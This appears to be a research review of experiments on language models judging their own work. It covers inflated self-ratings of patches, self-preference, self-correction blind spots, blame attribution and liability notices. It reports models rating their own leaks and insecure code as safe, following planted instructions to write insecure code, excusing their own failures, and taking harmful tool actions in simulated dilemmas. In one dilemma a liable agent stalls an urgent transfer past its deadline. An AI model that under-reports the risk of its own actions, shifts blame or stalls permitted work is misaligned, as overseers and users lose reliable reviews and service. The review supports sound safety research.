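Giving extra weight to a visible earlier answer would be sensible for a model that reasons at length before answering. If the software removes that reasoning from the conversation, only the answer remains, so o1-preview may have been right to be slower to discard a visible answer than to change a hidden one. It makes less sense for Gemma, which answered immediately and had the same question and the same knowledge of geography on the second turn. When its answer was hidden and it received no advice, its average confidence was almost exactly the same as before. Gemma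 therefore didn't need to see its answer to recover what it knew, and it was wrong to add 21 points to its confidence for a repeat of its own opinion.

The attribution control makes the error look worse. Another model's agreement is usually better evidence than one's own repeated answer, because the other model might draw on different information. If Gemma has 75% confidence in b, and an independent model with 75% accuracy also says b, Gemma's confidence should rise to 90%. Instead, Gemma became less likely to change the answer only when it was attributed to Gemma itself. Giving extra weight to its own answer was not defensible, though giving little weight to the other model's was, since models of similar size may have learned from much the same text and the prompt called the other model's accuracy unknown.

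This doesn't look like self-justification, however, because Gemma's confidence rose even when there was no advice and nobody had questioned the answer. GPT-4o's tendency to stick to its answers almost disappeared when they were challenged, which is when self-justification should make it strongest. That evidence is weakened by the fact that GPT-4o also changed so many of its hidden answers that there was little room for a difference. A crude form of self-perception fits the results better, in which the model treats "your answer was b" as a reason to believe b, whether or not it adds any new information.

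### Hiding the earlier answer

If the sight of its own answer biases a model, the obvious remedy is to hide it. The results from Kumaran and colleagues show why this can backfire. They compared each model's final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule would give. Positive figures mean too much confidence and negative ones too little:

| Model | No advice, visible | No advice, hidden | Opposing advice, visible | Opposing advice, hidden |
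|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.21 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.14 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o | +0.14 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Masking the models' earlier answers fixed the smaller Gemma and helped the larger one when they received no advice. But when the advice opposed the earlier answer, masking made all three models worse, because it removed the bias that had limited their overreaction. A developer who masks an agent's earlier decisions before showing it a critic's comments may get an agent that gives in to every critic.

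Telling a model to disregard what it has seen doesn't seem to work either. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with race and gender instead of earlier answers. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without these details about the applicant. The details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. When it was asked to ignore them, its answers were further from the ones it gave without them, at 4.64, and when it was asked what it would have said if it hadn't known them, the distance was 9.24. The instructions did reduce some of the average bias toward particular groups, but the model was very bad at guessing how it would have answered without the details.

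A model can, however, find out how it would answer without the biasing information by asking a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a question to such a copy, which sees only what the request contains. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted question, both models mostly adopted it, and the significant group biases disappeared. The method worked less well for disputes in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% when it didn't, or 79% overall. When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they used it too rarely. GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, so a developer would do better to run the comparison automatically.

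That study did not test hiding a model's own past decisions, but its method is easy to adapt. In the Norwick search, the agent's software could send a fresh copy of the agent the whole record of searches without saying who ran them, and ask where to look next. This would remove the stated ownership but keep the information about what the agent has already tried, which would be lost if the record were deleted.

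Deleting the earlier conversation had disappointing results in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), where models revised a draft using exact reports of its errors. With the draft and report held fixed, the deletion made a Llama model 42 percentage points more likely to escape a failing state on its next attempt, and a GLM model 49 points more likely. Most of these attempts still failed in the end, so an agent that abandons its old approach more readily doesn't necessarily find a better one. On some other combinations of model and task, deleting the conversation made escape less likely.

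*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that disabling some of a model's internal components weakens the link between its earlier and later answers. In some models, this also changes the answers they give when there is no earlier answer. The paper advises testing the method on the task at hand before using it in practice.

For questions like the latitude ones, a developer could avoid both of Gemma's errors by keeping the model's judgment separate from the advice. A fresh copy of the model answers the question without seeing the first answer or the advice, and the software combines the copy's confidence with the adviser's accuracy using Bayes' rule. If the copy is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the combined confidence is 56%, so the software keeps the answer. This method requires the model's confidence to be well calibrated and the adviser's accuracy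 to have been measured, and often neither is true for an agent in the middle of a long task.

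## Experiments in which a model grades its own work

Developers often ask an agent to check work it has just finished. For example, a coding agent may review its own changes before submitting them, or an assistant with access to email may have to judge whether a message is safe to send. In these experiments the model only has to say how good its work is, whereas in the latitude experiments it had to decide whether to keep its answer.

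Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that a model's rating of a piece of work can depend on where in the conversation the work appears. They define self-attribution bias as rating the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### The same patch in three places

Much of their material was patches, short code changes meant to fix a reported bug. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in public software projects. The researchers chose bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be reasonably common. Each project's own tests then showed whether a patch worked.

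A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale in three formats. In the first, it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. In the second, the patch was in the model's previous turn, and the user's next message asked for a rating. In the third, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation, with no sign that the model had written it.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

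| Where the model's own patch appears | AUROC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| User message in a fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8% |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11% |

An AUROC of 0.89 means about eleven times as many mistakes as in the fresh conversation. Most of the increase came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. Self-justification would produce this pattern, but a patch that already scores nine out of ten can gain only one more point, so the limit of the scale may account for some of the difference.

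The bias also affected judgments about safety. In one experiment, the researchers added code comments, disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to write insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. The model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in one of the formats that presented it as the model's own.

In another experiment, the model worked through a company's email and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was a fifth to a tenth as common. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

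The computer-use ratings may somewhat exaggerate the bias. Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or replaced the action with a safer one. A model that denies having clicked a dangerous link probably thinks clicking it was a bad idea, so the analysis may have lost some of the most critical responses.

### When another model did the work

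Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches. When they placed another model's patch in the rating model's previous turn (a prefill), the AUROC stayed at 0.99, and for most pairs of models, correctness ratings rose little or not at all.

In the coding experiments, the large effect appeared when a model had actually written the patch and also owned it by position. Actual authorship alone was not enough to produce the bias, because models judged their own patches well in a fresh conversation, and neither was ownership by position alone. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent only on other models' patches would therefore miss the problem.

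The paper is inconsistent about which model's ratings produced the AUROC values. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the rater, but in a figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the self-ratings and the ratings of another model's work came from different models. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 for a model's own patches doesn't depend on this comparison, and ratings from other pairs of models show the same general pattern.

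The bias did not always shrink when someone else had produced the work. In one set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scams, the rating models had generated none of the actions. They still rated the actions considerably less risky when these were placed in their own turn. Some models also favored other models' work placed in their own turn when they judged insecure code or stories about ethical dilemmas.

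If a model appears from such a record to have clicked a link, it might reasonably infer that it checked the link first, as self-perception theory would suggest. The safety of a link often depends on facts outside the text, whereas a patch contains most of what a reviewer needs to judge it.

The result was different for essays on ethical questions, which the models also had not written. Seven of the ten models judged the essays more harshly on average when the conversation presented the essays as the model's own work. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points, while the largest shift toward leniency, by Claude 3.5 Haiku, was only 0.74 points. The paper's text describes lenient shifts as more common, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

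Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason when it judged insecure code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though the bias weakened in some cases. The researchers suggest that these interactions were less truly the model's own, because the software had removed the reasoning that led to the patch.

All of these tasks were short and used simple prompts, so the study doesn't show how the bias changes over a long run. An agent that has worked for hours has a much longer record of decisions and may have replaced part of it with a summary. The bias could grow as the agent builds more on an early mistake, or fade as the original decision becomes a small part of the transcript.

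### Telling the model who wrote it

Telling a model that it had written a patch shifted its ratings much less than placing its own patch in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh conversation and said either that the model had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. A given model's average ratings in these three cases were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

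This result can be reconciled with the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where attributing the answer to another model removed Gemma's tendency to keep it. Gemma's answer probably remained in its own earlier turn, whereas Khullar and colleagues labeled patches in user messages, where there was no effect of being in the model's own turn to remove. Both results fit the idea that a label can cancel that effect but not create it.

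An experimenter could test this explanation by leaving a model's patch in its earlier turn but telling the model that another model wrote it. If the inflated rating then falls to its level in the fresh conversation, the two findings are compatible.

Khullar and colleagues may have already run something close to this test. They say in an appendix that the rating models in the cross-model experiments were told that a different model generated the output. If the prompts included this statement when the patch was in an assistant turn, the statement could have removed the bias, and actual authorship might matter less than it appears to.

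Labels alone can also have an effect when quality is a matter of taste. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To keep the models' own wording out of the material, they gave each model 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as characters and events, and had it choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

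Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections once the analysis controlled for how good each model's choices were and how strict each judge was. This result excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections. At least 81% of their ratings for each quality fell on two neighboring scores.

The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's, while the true source made practically no difference. All ten judges favored work labeled as their own, though in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 marked up work labeled as its own but didn't reliably mark down work labeled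 as another model's, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale. It also raised novelty scores but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A shift of 0.20 is well within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues treated as minor, so the two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions. Most likely, stated ownership has a small effect that researchers can detect if they control the quality of the work closely enough.

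Naming the model that wrote an answer is not quite the same as telling a judge that the answer is its own, because a real model's name carries a reputation and the judge may not know its own name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing which model had written each answer reduced the judges' preference for their own by about 8%. By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models' preferences followed whatever identity the researchers assigned them, even a false one.

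### Preferring one's own answer

Much of the older research tests whether a judge favors its own answer over a competitor's, a tendency known as self-preference. It doesn't change how the judge sees a single piece of work. Self-preference is hard to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answer because it is better.

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the judge's answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this isn't enough, because a question that was too hard for a model to answer well may also be too hard for it to judge. The model will then sometimes vote for its own bad answer by guessing.

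The researchers therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. On a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had given its own worse answers an average of 39.1% of its vote, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Gemma 2 9B had given its own 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave other models', so a substantial preference remained. About half of the earlier results that the researchers checked lost statistical significance under this comparison.

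*The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses another control. It compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. But a model has the same beliefs when it judges as when it writes. If it wrongly thinks a drug is safe for pregnant patients, it will recommend the drug and then approve of the recommendation, even if it doesn't know who wrote it.

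In the comparison by Khullar and colleagues, the same model rates the same patch with the same knowledge in every format, so a shared mistake can't explain why the rating changes. This makes their experiment better evidence about ownership than most studies of self-preference, even though it covers fewer kinds of work.

### Errors that models leave alone

A model can also fail to criticize its work because it doesn't stop to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. For example, "The answer is 3" follows the question of what 1 + 1 is. The model replies to the error when it is in the user's message, but continues writing from it when it is in the model's own turn.

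Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as follows:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after an error in the user's turn, but 28% of the time after an error in its own turn. Its blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning was 64.5%.

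The models had not made the inserted errors, so this is a large effect of position. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect that Khullar and colleagues found for other models' patches, because they asked the model for a rating, while Tsui tested whether it would correct itself without being asked. Tsui's two conditions also differ in what they require, since a model replying to a false statement would naturally correct it, but a model in the middle of its own answer has to interrupt itself. Tsui therefore claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

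The effect is also much smaller for mistakes that models really make. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own replies and presented them in user messages, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed many of the others because they didn't know the right answers, in which case moving the errors to a user message wouldn't help.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's recorded thoughts and told the agent to audit its reasoning. In other conditions, they put the same statement, word for word, in a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory before giving the same instruction. The judge counted a correction only if the agent explicitly said the statement was wrong.

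On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never did so when the statement appeared only in its thoughts, but did so 86.7% of the time when the statement also appeared in the memory block. Qwen2.5 72B's rate rose from 16.7% to 70%. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and task showed a significant increase in at least one condition.

To test whether repeating the statement helped just by drawing attention to it, Chen and colleagues repeated it inside the agent's own thoughts. This raised Qwen's rate by only 6.7 percentage points. Putting the statement in brackets or other neutral markers helped more, by 17 to 23 points, and adding the memory role raised the rate by a further 30. So part of the benefit came from making the statement stand out, and part from presenting it as something other than the agent's own thinking.

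The correction rates alone make these agents look more stubborn than they were. They often calculated the right answer without mentioning the earlier mistake, and moving the statement hardly changed the accuracy of their final answers. Each combination had only about 30 problems, which the researchers had selected because the model failed to correct itself at first. The study shows that models can fail to acknowledge their errors, but it doesn't show how often this harms an agent's work.

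Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In five common collections of example conversations, the median reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In one collection written by reasoning models, the median reply contained 170 of them. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from a similar collection reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after an error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across models. Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and sometimes did better with errors in their own turn.

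That last result is consistent with the finding that reasoning didn't eliminate self-attribution bias, because a model can learn to notice mistakes while solving a problem without becoming fair at grading a finished solution, which is a different task.

### Familiar wording, assistant training or commitment

A model may rate its own work highly because the wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its own text usually consists of tokens to which it gives a high probability. If it grades predictable text higher, it will favor its own work even without recognizing it as its own.

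Familiarity explains some of the older findings on self-preference, but probably not all of them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' leniency toward their own and others' outputs when both were about equally predictable to the judge. The ratio of the two would be 1 if there were no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, it was 1.03 for health questions and 1.48 for code, so familiarity could account for nearly all the self-preference on health questions but not on code.

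Familiarity alone also cannot explain the results of Khullar and colleagues. The wording of a patch is just as familiar in a user message as in an assistant turn, yet the model was lenient only when the patch appeared in an assistant turn. Something about that position must make the familiar wording matter.

Training may provide that link. After a model learns to predict ordinary text, developers train it to answer as an assistant, usually concentrating on the assistant's side of the conversation. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how this later training changes the way a model reads its own words. They gave Llama 3.1 70B its own answers and answers from four other models, placing them in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside the chat format. They then measured the model's entropy, which is low when it is confident about the next token.

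The model was more confident when it read its own text, and even more confident when that text was in the assistant's turn. The version without assistant training showed almost no such pattern. The researchers followed another model, OLMo-3 32B, through each step of its training. After the first step, learning from example replies, it was more confident with its own text only if that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Later steps extended the effect to other positions.

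This resembles the combination of position and authorship that inflated ratings of code. It also fits *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), which found that Llama 3.1 70B can recognize its own writing from a sentence or two, and that this recognition centers on the assistant character. But a model that is more confident about the next word doesn't necessarily rate the previous words more highly. To establish a link, researchers would have to show that the models with the largest gain in confidence also inflate their ratings the most, or change the confidence directly and see whether the ratings change too.

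Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that a model uses a different internal process when it explicitly reports whether a reply was its own. That could help explain why telling a model that it wrote a patch has so little effect. The statement may not trigger whatever happens when the model reads its own words in its own turn.

Khullar and colleagues favor a third explanation, in which producing something acts as a commitment that affects later judgments. Their multiple-choice tests offer some support for this. Models rated all the options, chose one and then rated them all again, and they tended to rate their choice higher the second time. The models had not written the options, so familiarity with their own wording can't explain the increase. However, the effect was weaker and less consistent than in the coding tests, and a model could also treat its choice as evidence that the option was good.

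Commitment in a language model can only work through the transcript, so this explanation is hard to separate from the effect of assistant training. An experiment could try to separate the two by having a model read two patches by other models, choose one to submit and rate both. In a control condition, the software would choose at random and announce the choice in the model's turn. If the chosen patch's rating rises more when the model chooses, then choosing has an effect beyond the position and wording of the announcement.

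### Review in a fresh conversation

If a model rates an action too generously when it appears in the model's own turn, a developer can copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating, as Khullar and colleagues recommend. This requires no new model, and in their coding experiment it kept the AUROC at 0.99.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh reviews directly, with less encouraging results. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them in different ways. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

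| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review after seeing the first | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004). It was also slightly better than a single review in that conversation, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the single review. Song later excluded one set of reviews because he could not confirm from the records that they were unedited model output, and the advantage was no longer significant.

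The planted errors may partly explain why the results differ from those of Khullar and colleagues. Claude had written the documents but not the mistakes in them, and self-attribution bias in coding was weak for work a model hadn't produced. Song's reviewers also had to find errors instead of rating a whole patch. A model that finds only about a quarter of the errors in any conversation is limited more by its ability to spot them than by leniency.

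A reviewer from another developer may notice different things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one fresh review by Claude plus one by another model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

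Finding more errors isn't always an improvement either. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and their reviews did not significantly improve accuracy. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family needed 2.3. Rejecting correct answers did little damage only because the model that revised them usually gave the same answer again. It did so in 15 of 18 cases and switched to a wrong answer in the other three.

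For code, a developer can reduce both kinds of mistake by giving the patch to a fresh reviewer and running the project's tests before acting on the review. The test results don't depend on who wrote the patch, but tests catch only problems someone thought to test for. A fresh reviewer is most useful for finding other problems, such as a security flaw in a program that otherwise works.

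## Experiments on blame and liability

When a task fails and the agent blames vague instructions, the developer may rewrite them. If the agent blames its own reasoning instead, it can try again more carefully. An agent that habitually excuses itself will lead people to fix things that aren't broken.

### One failure, two viewpoints

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* tests whether models blame their own failures on circumstances but blame another agent's failures on that agent. Bobo Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of failures with no clear culprit. In half, an agent works for a human, and in the other half, it works with another agent. In one record, an agent asks another to clean up the code in a file. The second agent removes 12 lines of unused code, leaves the tests unchanged and reports that it has finished. The request may have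 been too vague, or the second agent may have been wrong not to ask what "clean up" meant.

Each model judged every record twice, once as the actor, told that the work "was performed by YOU", and once as the observer, reviewing the work of "ANOTHER agent". Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (a fault in the agent) and an external one (such as a vague request). Ownership was only stated, since the model had done none of the work in either role. The study therefore lacks the actual authorship that mattered for lenient ratings of code in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues.

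The table shows the percentage of records for which each model's two answers differed. In an "excuse", the actor blamed circumstances and the observer blamed the agent. In the reverse, the actor blamed the agent and the observer blamed circumstances.

| Model | Human partner: excuse | Human partner: reverse | Agent partner: excuse | Agent partner: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
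| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |

Li and colleagues measure how much the viewpoint matters by adding the two kinds of disagreement together. Subtracting them is more informative, because a model that is unsure will sometimes change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, and it should do so about equally often in each direction. With another agent as the partner, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 65% of records as the reviewer but in only 45% as the agent itself. This difference of 20 percentage points is substantial for a change of label. The difference was 23 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 for GPT-5. With a human partner, there were five records in which GPT-5.1 blamed the agent only as the reviewer and one in which it did so only as the agent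 itself, which could easily be chance.

GPT-5.1 may seem almost impartial when it works with people because it blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94% of the human-agent records, which left very little room for excuses. When the other possible culprit was an agent, that figure fell to 42%, and GPT-5.1 excused itself as often as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did. These results give little support to the idea that more capable models are less biased.

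The models may have blamed the agent so readily because they were trained to please users. The records may also have contributed, because the instructions for writing the human-agent cases called for a user who leaves out something "that seems obvious to a human", and an agent that misses the obvious has arguably failed. The records were designed to have no correct answer, so they can show that a model is inconsistent but not whether the actor or the observer was right.

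Besides ownership, the two prompts also differ in the model's role. Only the observer is a reviewer, whose job is to find faults. A model might blame the agent more often as a reviewer, even when reviewing its own work. An experimenter could test this by making the model a reviewer in both prompts and changing only whose work it reviews.

### Training a model to check its first reaction

To develop a remedy, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause, so they used a system that retrieves evidence and then has a model answer a question from it. When the answer is wrong, the cause is external to the answering model if necessary evidence is missing, and internal if all of it is there.

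The researchers' method, ReTAS, teaches a model to explain a result in three steps. The model states the reaction its role suggests, checks that reaction against the evidence, and reaches a conclusion. GPT-5.1 wrote training examples from the viewpoints of a defensive agent and a critical reviewer, and both had to reach the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these examples and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, naming the right cause and answering the question correctly.

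| Version of Qwen3-4B | Financial questions: right cause | Financial questions: excuses | Database questions: right cause | Database questions: excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Untrained, with the three steps in the prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained with ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Its answers also improved, with F1 scores rising from 62.5 to 72.1 on financial questions and from 55.1 to 63.5 on database questions. Adding the three steps to the prompt achieved part of the benefit without any training.

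These tests probably exaggerate the original problem, because the prompts cast the model as either a defensive executor or a critical observer. A model that makes excuses when prompted to be defensive is partly following instructions. The 200 ambiguous records are a fairer test, since their prompts don't ask for defensiveness. On these records, a model trained only on the financial questions made excuses in 11% of the agent-agent cases, compared with 29% for the untrained model.

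The database result is also less impressive than it looks. In 672 of the 1,034 test cases, the original answer was correct, so there was no error to blame on anything. If the accuracy figure covers all 1,034 cases, a program that always reported success would be right 65% of the time, more often than the trained model, and would never make an excuse. Even after training, swapping the role changed the model's verdict in 21.9% of the database cases.

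### An excuse that came from position

Agents can also judge themselves and others differently when none of them is making excuses. In *Audit Without Verification*, Paul-Peter Arslan simulated a supply chain of six agents, from certifying raw materials to delivering goods to a shop. He introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, and each agent reported any problem it noticed and the step where it thought the problem began. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies.

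At first, the agents seemed to protect their own companies. These are the shares of cases in which they correctly located the fault:

| Model and number of companies | Fault began in own company | Fault began in another company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, three | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, six | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six | 18.5% | 63.8% |

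The gap is large and appears in both models, but it comes from the agents' positions in the chain. With six companies, for example, an agent's own company is at fault only if the fault entered at that agent's step, while agents in other companies are further from the fault in the chain.

Position alone can produce such a gap. Suppose every agent always accuses step 1, whichever company it works for. A fault can enter at five steps, and when it enters at an agent's own step, only the agent at step 1 is right, so accuracy about one's own company is 20%. A fault at step 1 has five agents after it, a fault at step 2 has four, and so on, which makes 15 combinations of a fault and a later agent. The accusation is right in the five where the fault is at step 1, or 33%. These agents appear to shield their own companies by 13 points, although the one at step 1 accuses itself every time. GPT-4.1 mini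 behaved much like this, blaming step 1 for 95% of the faults that consisted of a missing record.

To remove the confound, Arslan compared agents at the same distance from the fault. In a single-company chain, agents one step after the fault had an accuracy of 97.7%, 5.4% or 16.4%, depending on where the fault had entered. Agents at the same positions in a three-company chain had accuracies of 97.6%, 1.6% and 17.3%, so Arslan rejected the self-protection hypothesis.

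The same problem arises in almost any study of ownership that uses a real record of work. An agent's own steps tend to fall in particular places in the record, such as the most recent entries or the ones just before a handover. If the agent judges its own steps differently from other agents' steps, the difference may therefore come from position rather than ownership. Li and colleagues avoid this by having the model judge the same record twice, so position can't explain their result, though the reviewer's job might.

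Mistaken blame can spread from one model to another, whatever its cause. Arslan gave the agents' reports to a separate auditing model. In the GPT-4.1 mini runs where no agent had named the true source, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. Deleting the line with each agent's suspected source raised this to 45.2%. When an agent had named the true source, the same deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. A developer who doubts the agents' impartiality could show the auditor only their observations, but this will sometimes withhold a correct diagnosis.

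Excluding the agents involved in a failure from judging its cause doesn't necessarily improve the judgment. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had each agent assess the failed task independently and then vote privately on the cause. The combined votes beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test, by as much as 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they often converged on the wrong culprit. The experiment compares many judges with one, so it doesn't show that any individual agent was fair to itself. The other agents can outvote one that excuses itself, which may be the best reason to let it take part.

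### Credit for wins and blame for losses

People can also claim more responsibility for successes than for failures. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared this bias in 764 people and 800 agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. The players worked in pairs, each choosing one of nine places to look for food. Places nearer a predator offered larger rewards but a greater risk of attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each player then privately stated their share of the credit for a win or the blame for a loss, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

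On average, people's share of the credit was 0.081 higher than their share of the blame, while the agents' share was 0.031 higher. The agents' gap was smaller partly because they chose an even split in 74% of rounds, which shows no bias in either direction.

The averages for rounds in which the partners made different choices are more revealing:

| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
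|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |
| Both partners together | 1.125 | 0.919 | 1.090 | 0.998 |

If both partners divided responsibility fairly, their shares would add up to 100%. Between them, human partners claimed about 12% too much credit for successes and left about 8% of the blame for losses unclaimed. Agent partners claimed about 9% too much credit between them but accepted practically all of the blame. These sums are approximate because they combine averages across players.

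The agents in the study by Okada and colleagues had made the choices they were judging, unlike those in the study by Li and colleagues. The agents saw these choices as rows in a table of past rounds, labeled as their own, rather than as earlier assistant turns. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, which answered without reasoning first. They also had no outside observer judge the same rounds, so the study can't show whether an agent would have blamed a stranger more for the same choice.

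### Liability for what comes next

Besides blaming an agent for past events, a developer can warn it that it will have to answer for its next decision. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on Qwen3-235B in simulated dilemmas from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and coding. In each dilemma, the agent had three legitimate tools and three harmful ones, such as a tool for falsifying records. A run counted as misconduct if it ended with the most serious harmful action.

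In one condition, a notice made the agent fully responsible for its decisions and warned that violations or errors could lead to audits, reduced privileges or termination. In another, the notice described the agent as an assistive tool and gave the user final authority and responsibility. The researchers compared these conditions in a main setting, where the simulated environment objected to harmful actions but allowed them, and a stricter one, where it blocked them.

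| Who was liable | Misconduct, main setting | Misconduct, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| The agent | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| The user | 76.9% | 88.2% |

In both settings, misconduct fell when the agent was liable and rose when the user was. The sizes of these effects are less certain, because the same model's misconduct rate was 86.4% in the study's main experiment, compared with the 70.3% baseline, under what seem to be the same conditions. That difference of 16.1 percentage points is larger than the effect of either notice in the main setting.

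The two notices also differ in more than who is liable. The agent's notice includes a threat of punishment, while the user's notice includes an order to carry out the user's instructions. That order might have increased misconduct regardless of who was liable.

Even when liability reduced misconduct, the agent didn't always behave better. In the stricter setting, most of the improvement came from runs in which the agent took a harmful step but did not complete the plan. Their share rose from 0.7% to 13.5% when the agent was liable, while the share of runs with no harmful action rose only from 19.6% to 23.7%. In one financial dilemma, the liable agent neither approved nor refused a customer's urgent transfer of $840,000. It repeated compliance checks until the deadline had passed, and its runs in this dilemma averaged 13.3 turns, compared with 1.0 to 3.2 under the other conditions.

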